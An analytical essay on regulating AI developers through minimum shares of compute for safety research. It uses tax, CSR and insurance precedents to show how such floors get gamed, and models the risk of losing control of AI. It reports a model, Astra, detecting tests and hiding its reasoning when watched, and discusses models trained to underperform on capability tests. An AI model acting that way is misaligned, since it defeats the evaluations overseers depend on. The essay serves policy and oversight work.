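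The agencies had no shareholders and little to gain from errors, and not every error was in their favour. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, ran the companion programme for two years when its budget was too small to require it. An AI developer would save money by leaving a subsidiary out of its total, and that total isn't public, so errors would probably be larger and harder to find.

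Correcting the errors took a long time. GAO's 1998 testimony *Federal Research* reports that only two of the five agencies it reviewed had ever audited their totals. The National Science Foundation's audit found more than $100 million of costs wrongly included in its total. For fiscal year 2014, 6 of the 11 agencies still failed to list or explain all their exclusions, according to GAO. A year later, the Defense Department hadn't submitted the spending data, so GAO couldn't determine whether it had complied at all. The department had accounted for almost half of the programme's money in 2011.

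The law required each agency to explain its method within four months of receiving its budget, but most sent the explanation after the year had ended, too late for the SBA to correct the total and the agency to adjust its spending. A law on AI compute could avoid this by requiring developers to submit every proposed exclusion, with its size in accelerator-hours, before the period begins. Any compute the regulator hadn't approved for exclusion would count towards the total.

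### How economists detected relabelling

China's InnoCom programme gives high-tech companies a corporate tax rate of 15 percent instead of the normal 25. Since 2008, companies have qualified only if they spend a minimum share of their sales on R&D. The minimum is 3 percent for companies with sales above 200 million yuan, 4 percent for those with sales between 50 million and 200 million, and 6 percent for those with sales below 50 million. Companies also have to meet conditions on their staff and products.

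Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, examined the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. In the 2011 records, large companies cluster at an R&D share of 3 percent, medium ones at 4 and small ones at 6, a pattern economists call bunching. No group clusters at another group's threshold. Without the tax cut, the number of companies should decline smoothly as the R&D share rises, with slightly more companies at 2.9 percent than at 3.1. Large foreign-owned companies, which had separate tax privileges until 2008, showed no bunching before that year and a clear cluster at 3 percent afterwards.

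To estimate how much R&D the programme added, Chen and colleagues grouped companies into narrow bands by R&D share and fitted a smooth curve through the bands far from the threshold. The curve estimates how many companies each band would have contained without the tax cut. The surplus above the threshold should match the shortage below it, because companies that moved up account for both. They compared the actual distribution with the curve and found that average R&D in the affected range was 25 percent higher in 2011 for large companies, 17 percent for medium ones and 10 percent for small ones.

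These are increases in reported R&D, and the cluster would look the same whether companies hired engineers or booked travel expenses as research. To tell these apart, Chen and colleagues used the fact that Chinese accounting puts R&D under administrative expenses, along with office equipment, business travel and administrative salaries. At each threshold, the other administrative expenses drop abruptly. For large companies the drop equals 0.8 percent of sales, about a quarter of the R&D they needed to report. A company that really does more research has no obvious reason to spend less on travel at exactly that point. Sales and other costs don't change abruptly there, and companies could not easily invent expenses, because the tax authority also holds invoices from the firms they trade with.

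The drop doesn't directly measure relabelling, since the companies that choose to reach the threshold differ from those that don't. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which each company weighs the cost of real research against the risk of punishment for relabelling. They adjusted it until it reproduced the patterns in large companies' records. The relabelled fraction is

δ = (reported R&D − real R&D) / reported R&D

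and it averages 24.2 percent. It varies widely, from about 4 percent at the tenth percentile of companies to 42 percent at the ninetieth.

For a company with sales of 1 billion yuan that reports 30 million of R&D, the average implies 22.7 million of real research and 7.3 million of other expenses. If its real R&D had risen by 16 percent, as the median company's did in the model, it would have started from about 19.5 million, and its reported R&D would have grown by more than half. The split is uncertain. In a 2019 draft, Chen and colleagues attributed only 30 percent of the increase to relabelling, much less than in this example. Some of the drop in administrative expenses may also reflect real savings, or better accounting of research that companies had undercounted.

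Accountants can usually tell a travel bill from research spending, and applicants had to undergo a special audit, yet companies still relabelled a good deal. The line between safety and capability research is much less clear, so AI developers could probably relabel more with less risk. The 24 percent figure shouldn't be applied to them, however, because it depends on the size of the tax cut and the strength of Chinese enforcement. In the model, a larger tax cut increases both real research and the relabelled fraction. Heavier penalties for missing a safety floor could likewise increase both real safety research and the relabelled fraction if audits remained weak.

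The bunching method wouldn't work for AI, because there are too few frontier developers to form a distribution. A regulator could instead track one developer's share over time. A share that stayed between 25.0 and 25.5 percent for twelve consecutive quarters would suggest that managers steer towards a 25 percent floor, but an honest company would do that too.

The comparison with neighbouring expenses is more promising but needs some adapting. When a developer's safety share rises, another share must fall. It would be suspicious if nearly all of the increase came from the work most easily mistaken for safety research, such as human-feedback training, while the company's models still received as much of that training as before. A regulator can run this test only if developers report such categories separately, starting before the floor takes effect.

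### Generous companies that cut back

Since the fiscal year that ended in March 2015, India has required certain companies to spend 2 percent of their profit on corporate social responsibility (CSR). The rule covers companies with a net profit of at least 50 million rupees, then about $770,000, and others with large sales or net worth. Qualifying causes include education, health and the environment.

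A floor can cause displacement, in which companies cut voluntary spending. Detecting this requires knowing what companies spent before the floor existed, which most Indian companies hadn't had to disclose. But the securities regulator had ordered the 100 largest to report their CSR spending a year earlier. Dharmapala and Khanna (2016), in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, found complete figures for 55 of them.

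Of these, 45 had spent less than 2 percent of their profit, and they raised their spending from 14.1 to 22.6 billion rupees. The other 10 had already spent 2 percent or more, and they cut their spending from 16.4 to 13 billion rupees, or from about 2.7 to 2.2 percent of profit. Their cuts offset 40 percent of the first group's increase.

The cut might have had another cause, since there were so few companies and no large ones were exempt from the law. For example, high spenders might have returned to normal after an unusual year. In that case, companies spending between 1 and 2 percent, which were at or above the median, should have cut back too, but they spent more. Also, many companies spent exactly 2 percent in the second year, some after raising their spending and others after cutting it.

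In *Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?*, Rajgopal and Tantri (2023) likewise found that companies which had spent voluntarily cut back. Columbia Business School's summary of the research, *What Happens When CSR Is Mandated?* (2022), puts the cut at 33 percent and concludes that total spending fell. An earlier version of the study put the cut at 67 percent, according to Columbia Business School. Dharmapala and Khanna found that total spending rose, at least among the 55 large companies in the first year. The evidence that voluntary spenders cut back is therefore fairly strong, but the effect on total spending is unclear.

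Dharmapala and Khanna suggest that CSR had served as a signal. A company that spent 4 percent when others spent nothing stood out. Once everyone spends 2 percent, it might have to spend 8 to stand out as much, and may decide that this isn't worth the money. Columbia quotes an Indian executive who said that giving had once built the company's reputation but "now it's just about legal compliance." The definition of CSR may also have discouraged some projects. According to *Focus on Private Sector* (2015), existing schemes didn't count if they also benefited the company, so companies might drop them. Defining safety research to exclude anything that also improves capability could have the same effect.

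Displacement in AI would depend on the level of the floor. Suppose four developers with equal amounts of compute devote 11, 4, 3 and 2 percent of it to safety, an average of 5. If a 5 percent floor leads all four to devote exactly 5 percent, the total doesn't change. A 25 percent floor would require all four to increase their shares. The AI Futures Project's opening floor of around 5 percent is low enough to make displacement a real possibility, particularly at a company that uses its safety work to attract staff and customers.

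A legislator could require each developer to meet either the general floor or its own earlier share, whichever is higher. That would prevent the cut, but it would reward companies that had done little and give any company that expected the law a reason to keep its share low beforehand. It would also require reliable figures from before the law. The only published figure is Anthropic's for one week in July 2026, so a duty to disclose shares should take effect at least a year before any floor.

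### Insurers whose costs rose

The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, sets a minimum medical loss ratio, which is roughly the share of premiums that an insurer spends on its customers' medical care. The minimum is 80 percent for policies sold to individuals and small employers and 85 percent for large employers. Legislators wanted to lower premiums by limiting what insurers keep for administration and profit.

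An insurer that collects $100 million in premiums and pays $75 million in claims is 5 points below an 80 percent minimum. To comply, it can refund $5 million, reduce premiums to $93.75 million so that claims make up 80 percent of them, or let claims rise to $80 million. The insurer keeps less in every case, so it has little reason to bargain hard with hospitals over the $5 million.

The rule also gives insurers that already comply less incentive to reduce claims spending. As the blog Healthcare Economist (2023) explains, an insurer without a minimum ratio keeps everything it saves. Under the rule, it can charge at most its claims divided by 0.8. With claims of $80 million, it can charge $100 million and keep $20 million for administration and profit. If it negotiates the claims down by $8 million to $72 million, it can charge only $90 million and keep $18 million, which is $2 million less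 than before.

*Cost of Service Regulation in U.S. Health Care* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2017) tested this with a difference-in-differences method, comparing how outcomes changed after the rule was introduced for insurers it affected and for others. The further an insurer had been below the minimum, the more its claims rose, almost one for one. Claims increased by 7 percent in the individual market and 2 percent in the group market, while premiums didn't change.

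Marone told the American Economic Association that some of the increase in claims had most likely lowered what patients paid themselves. But the insurers may also have paid hospitals more for the same treatment, and Cicala and colleagues make no claim about the overall effect on welfare. The average ratio in the individual market rose further, from 84.1 percent in 2011 to 92.9 percent in 2016, according to figures the economist Zhao cites. Since the average was already above the 80 percent minimum in 2011, the minimum can't explain all of that rise.

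An AI developer below a safety floor would be in a similar position to the insurer with $75 million in claims. It would have to give up the compute anyway, so it would gain little by using it carefully. It could run an experiment on a larger model than necessary, or repeat it ten times instead of three. If the floor is a share of spending, the developer could also overpay a contractor, perhaps one it partly owns. Inflated prices wouldn't help it meet a floor set in accelerator-hours, but running pointless jobs still would.

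Insurers have an incentive to spend more than the minimum on claims because their permitted profit is tied to their claims. None of the AI proposals limits profit, but the AI Futures Project's example limits capability research, which creates a weaker version of the same incentive. If at least 70 percent of compute must serve customers and at least 25 percent must go to safety, each chip used for capability research requires 14 chips that serve customers and 5 that do safety research. A developer that wanted more capability research might therefore fill the extra safety chips with whatever work qualified. But it would have to pay for those chips, while an insurer that saves less on claims has no such expense, so large-scale padding seems unlikely unless the rule counts old, cheap chips at full value.

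### What a company owes when it falls short

The four laws also differ in what a company loses by falling short, which affects how much it gains by cheating. Under the Chinese programme, a company just below the threshold loses the entire tax benefit. A company with sales of 1 billion yuan and profits of 100 million saves 10 million a year in tax if it qualifies. If its R&D spending is 1 million yuan short, it can gain that 10 million by relabelling 1 million of other spending as R&D.

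The American insurance rebate has no such cliff:

amount owed = (required share − actual share) × total

An insurer that falls $1 million short of its required spending owes its customers $1 million, so relabelling $1 million of expenses saves it at most that amount. By the same formula, a developer that used 22 percent of 100 million accelerator-hours for safety when the floor was 25 percent would owe 3 million hours. It could give those hours to outside safety researchers or add them to its own requirement for the next quarter, whereas refunding customers would do nothing for safety. Researchers who stood to receive the hours would have a reason to challenge a reported safety share that looked too high.

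Audits would also be less contentious if developers owed compute in proportion to their shortfall, because a one-point error in the sampled estimate would change the debt by only one point. If a large fine instead depends on whether the estimate falls above or below the floor, both sides will dispute every doubtful job.

Chen and colleagues argue that a tax authority that rewards only companies above a spending threshold can concentrate its audits on them, whereas a proportional tax credit spreads the audits over every company that does research. In their model, the credit is cheaper only when enforcement keeps the relabelled fraction below about 14 percent. This advantage of a threshold hardly applies to frontier AI, because a regulator could afford to audit every developer each year.

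India's original rule was the weakest. A company that spent less than the required 2 percent of its average profits could publish an explanation instead. Of 53 large companies with usable data, only about a third spent the full amount. Nearly all the others gave explanations, which Dharmapala and Khanna describe as generally short on detail and often unconvincing. A company that gave no explanation faced a fine of 10,000 rupees for the first day and 1,000 for each further day, or about 374,000 rupees over a year. That was less than the 1 million rupees that a company with average profits of 50 million was required to spend. The company's officers could also be fined.

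The rebate formula is too lenient on a developer that hides a shortfall, because the developer would owe no more if caught than if it had reported honestly. With a 20 percent chance of detection, the debt for concealing 3 million hours would have to exceed 15 million hours to deter concealment.

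## When the required share is spent and risk does not fall

Once the penalty for concealment is large enough, a developer will normally spend the required compute hours on safety research. But a floor is meant to make a catastrophe less likely, and accurate accounts can't show whether the hours did so. A developer can truthfully report a 25 percent share even if its researchers could do little with the compute they were given.

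### Compute that counts but hardly helps

Dean and Larsen also propose weighting accelerator-hours by type of chip, which removes most of the gain from giving safety researchers the oldest hardware. This weighting doesn't help a researcher whose model needs more memory than those chips have, or whose 2,500 chips are spread over ten buildings with slow connections between them.

Interruptions can waste much more. Schedulers usually let urgent jobs take chips from less urgent ones, and a company could run all its safety jobs at the lowest priority. Suppose a job needs T uninterrupted hours and has to start again after each interruption. If interruptions come at random, every g hours on average, the expected running time is

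running time = g × (e^(T/g) − 1)

If a 60-hour job on 512 chips is interrupted every 30 hours on average and starts over each time, it takes about 192 hours to finish. The ledger would show roughly 98,000 accelerator-hours spent on safety research for a result that needed 30,720. If the job saved its progress every five hours, it would take about 65 hours, but someone has to write and test the code for saving and resuming.

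A company can also deliver the compute late. If its fleet stays the same size, it could give safety research no chips for the first nine weeks of a quarter and 81 percent of them for the last four, which averages 25 percent. Researchers whose experiments each take three weeks and build on the previous one's results could run four in a quarter with steady compute, but only one in those last four weeks. If the company released a new model in week ten, the results would come too late to affect the release.

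An auditor can find these problems in the scheduler's log, which shows how long each job waited and how often other jobs interrupted it. The law could require that safety jobs wait no longer, and be interrupted no more often, than capability jobs of similar size. Such a rule would have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team, because executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips.

The log can't show whether an experiment was worth running. A developer with compute hours to use up may choose an experiment because it uses a lot of them. Even a sincere developer may run short of good ideas if its safety compute triples while its research team stays the same size.

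### What a larger share buys in Gan's model

Gan builds these diminishing returns into the model. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, at a speed proportional to

y = ψ + (1 − ψ) × (s / 0.05)^α

where s is safety's share of compute and 0.05 is its usual share. The fraction of learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as studying models already in use, is ψ, and α determines how fast returns diminish. Gan sets both to one half. Raising s from 5 to 14.8 percent then triples the compute but speeds up learning by only 36 percent. If nine tenths of learning needed no dedicated compute, the speedup would be 7 percent.

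The danger per month is

λ = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S)

Here h is the monthly danger of operating a model at the current level of capability, and k is the danger from each further gain in capability. Knowledge reduces both in the same proportion. Adding up λ over the whole period gives H, and the probability of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI, is 1 − e^(−H).

The period runs from when AI can fully automate coding to when it outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and lasts 18 months at full speed. The regulator tries to minimise the danger within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received in those 18 months, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, roughly the time a foreign rival would need to catch up.

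In the model, the value of services grows with the square root of customers' compute. Losing 11.5 percent of that value therefore means cutting customers' share of compute from 45 to about 35.2 percent (45 × 0.885²). The difference goes to safety research, whose share rises from 5 to 14.8 percent. Capability research keeps its 50 percent, so advances arrive no later. The probability of catastrophe falls from an assumed 75 percent to 57.7 percent.

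If customers give up the same total value of services but give up more of it early, the probability falls to 51.0 percent. The best schedule Gan found starts with more than a third of compute in safety research and returns to 5 percent by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. Customers lose little from early cuts because the company still has fewer chips and weaker models to serve them with, and knowledge gained early protects against almost all of the danger. A simpler schedule, which puts 25.8 percent of compute into safety research for the first three tenths of the capability range and 5 percent afterwards, lowers the probability to 52.1 percent.

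A floor that pools accelerator-hours over a long period would encourage companies to use them late. If the fleet doubles every six months, 1% of it provides eight times as many hours at the end of the 18 months as at the start, so a company could meet the total mainly with late hours. Quarterly floors that start high would fit Gan's result better.

The advice to spend early conflicts with the AI Futures Project's view that extra time is most valuable late. In Gan's model, spending late could be better only if safety research became more than about three times as productive over the period. The model also assumes that the danger ends when the period does, and that learning depends on safety's share of compute rather than the number of chips.

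In the baseline, it is better to take extra safety compute from customers than from capability research, but this reverses if capability research uses more than 64 percent of the total. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, and Gan concludes that the extra safety compute should come from capability research. But the 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64 percent.

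The 75 percent risk at full speed is an assumption from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause at the start would lower that risk to 40 percent. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead, the early schedule lowers it to 13.8 percent, and if it is 5 percent, the schedule lowers it to 2.6 percent.

The productivity of safety research matters at least as much. If it is only 25 percent of what Gan assumes and the underlying dangers are the same, the probability at full speed is 97.9 percent. A constant safety share of 14.5 percent lowers it only to 96.8 percent, so a developer could comply every quarter and barely reduce the risk.

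A floor on safety compute can even increase the danger. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) tests a rule that gives safety research 25 percent of compute, capability research only 7.7 percent, and customers the rest. If safety research produces no knowledge, this rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer at each dangerous level of capability. The probability would not change if the compute for the safety floor came only from customers' share.

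### Which unknown matters most for setting a floor

A regulator has to set the floor before knowing how well safety research works. Gan measures the cost of this ignorance as regret. Regret is the probability of catastrophe under the rule the regulator chose, minus the lowest probability she could have achieved if she had known how safety research works. Gan considers 13 possibilities and looks for the constant shares that make the largest regret as small as possible. With the same limit on lost services, these are 50 percent for capability research, 14.5 percent for safety and 35.5 percent for customers. Four of the 13 cases show the pattern:

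| How safety research works | Risk at full speed | Risk under the chosen rule | Lowest achievable risk | Regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0% | 58.1% | 58.1% | 0 |
| A quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% | 96.8% | 0 |
| With spillover | 75.0% | 58.7% | 53.2% | 5.4 |
| With spillover, and more productive as the fleet grows | 59.2% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 5.9 |

The largest regret is 5.9 points. Knowing in advance whether safety work has spillover would reduce it to zero, but knowing whether safety work is weakly productive would not change it.

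A regulator who learned that safety research was weak would still choose the same shares, because she would still want as much of it as the limit on lost services allowed. Productivity affects how much protection an hour of safety research provides, but not how much service customers lose. Spillover does affect that loss. In Gan's spillover cases, five units of safety compute advance capability as much as one unit of capability research, so better models reach customers sooner and customers lose less than the regulator allowed for. She could have required more safety research within the same limit, and the 5.9 points measure that missed opportunity. The direct harm from spillover is small in this model, since the chosen rule leaves a risk of 58.7 percent with spillover and 58.1 percent without it.

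Productivity still matters when deciding whether to rely on a floor at all. If regret is zero but risk is 96.8 percent, no affordable constant share would have done noticeably better, so there is good reason to look for another kind of rule. Gan also assumes that the regulator can learn about spillover perfectly and at no cost.

The result suggests that auditors should classify jobs and also estimate spillover, for example by testing whether new safety methods raise a standard model's general capabilities. No comparable test measures how much a month of research lowers the chance of losing control of AI.

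### Limiting the risk itself

A regulator could avoid some of these problems by capping risk directly, which the AI Futures Project would ideally prefer. Its example is a cap of 1 percent existential risk per month. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would each estimate the risk a company poses over a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company. Companies would then benefit from precautions that a compute floor doesn't reward, such as withdrawing a model caught trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, or using an algorithm that is safer but ten times less efficient.

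The estimates would be hard to defend because assessors can't calibrate them against past catastrophes, and informed people disagree widely. Besides the 75 percent figure, Gan cites a forecasting group's estimate of a 25 percent chance of an AI takeover by 2100 and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. These figures estimate somewhat different things, but that explains only part of the gap.

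Pressure on assessors can also change an average of such judgements. If three equally weighted assessors estimate a company's monthly risk at 0.2, 0.5 and 2.4 percent, the average is 1.03 percent and the company fails. If the company persuades the third assessor to say 2.0 percent, the average is 0.9 percent and it passes. Nobody could prove from the records that the lower estimate was wrong.

Assessors may sometimes be unable to estimate the risk. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether its Astra model was safe, and that the company released it anyway. About half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. A legal limit on risk would need a rule for such cases, presumably that a company may not proceed until the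 assessors can reach a conclusion. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI's own framework has allowed it since 2025 to relax safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

Whether a risk limit can be met also depends heavily on how productive safety research is, which made no difference to the choice of floor in Gan's regret exercise. In Gan's companion paper, the limit is about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. With all compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the total is about 17 months. Development can last at most 30 months, including the year of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings would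 take more than 30 months, and no rule could meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

Fixed compute shares keep development dates the same however productive safety research is, but the risk depends on that productivity. A risk limit keeps risk down but may require far more delay than the law allows. In Gan's scenario, the limit requires a delay of 12 months if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter.

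Compute records would still be necessary under a risk limit. Lifland argues that verified disclosures of compute use are crucial to nearly every proposal for slowing AI development without shutting off the chips, because a company could otherwise do the prohibited work on compute that nobody effectively monitors.

### A floor that changes with measured capability

Auditors can at least test a compute floor against records. Dean and Larsen think determined companies could evade their basic disclosure method, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. Even if they are too optimistic, the error would be far smaller than in current estimates of catastrophic risk. The AI Futures Project recommends starting with the rules that are simpler to carry out and suggests a pilot floor of 5 to 20 percent for safety compute. Risk assessors could gain experience in the meantime,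 and a legislator could let their findings justify raising the floor but not lowering it.

The group would also have the government measure how capable companies' models are, including those used only internally, and adjust the compute shares accordingly. The government could use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test results into one score, and preferably include some private tests that companies can't prepare for.

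*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) suggests raising the floor to 25 percent by the time models reach 205 points, and higher after that. The post puts Astra at 169. The 25 percent figure comes from the share of nuclear plants' capital costs that goes to safety. The 205 figure comes from the assumption that danger doubles with every 5 points, which ptd calls heavily simplified and inaccurate. The AI Futures Project's model puts AI that outperforms top experts at around 210 points. In Gan's model, a floor that began at 205 would therefore start near the end of the dangerous period, when most of the benefit of extra safety research has gone.

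With a single trigger, a small measurement error can also change the requirement sharply. If the floor jumps from 5 to 25 percent at 205 points, a company has a strong reason to keep its score at 204. If the floor instead rises steadily from 5 percent at 170 points to 25 percent at 205, an error of 2 points changes the requirement by only about 1 percentage point.

Companies could still train models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project expects auditors to detect this by training the models further on the tested tasks, which should bring back hidden abilities. It also expects them to have AI systems check the company's research for signs that it trained models to do badly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a measure based partly on perplexity, which gauges how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He would use it to set common limits that developers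 wouldn't cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. He didn't specify the first limit.

Capability measurements can also give a rough check on spillover. By Gan's formula, a company that cuts capability research from 50 to 5 percent of its compute should progress at about 32 percent of its former pace. If auditors measure 45 percent, the safety work may be advancing capability, or the company may be hiding research. But if pace depends less on compute, with an exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the expected pace is 50 percent, and a measurement of 45 percent would raise no suspicion. A regulator should therefore treat a mismatch as a reason to inspect the jobs before changing the floor.
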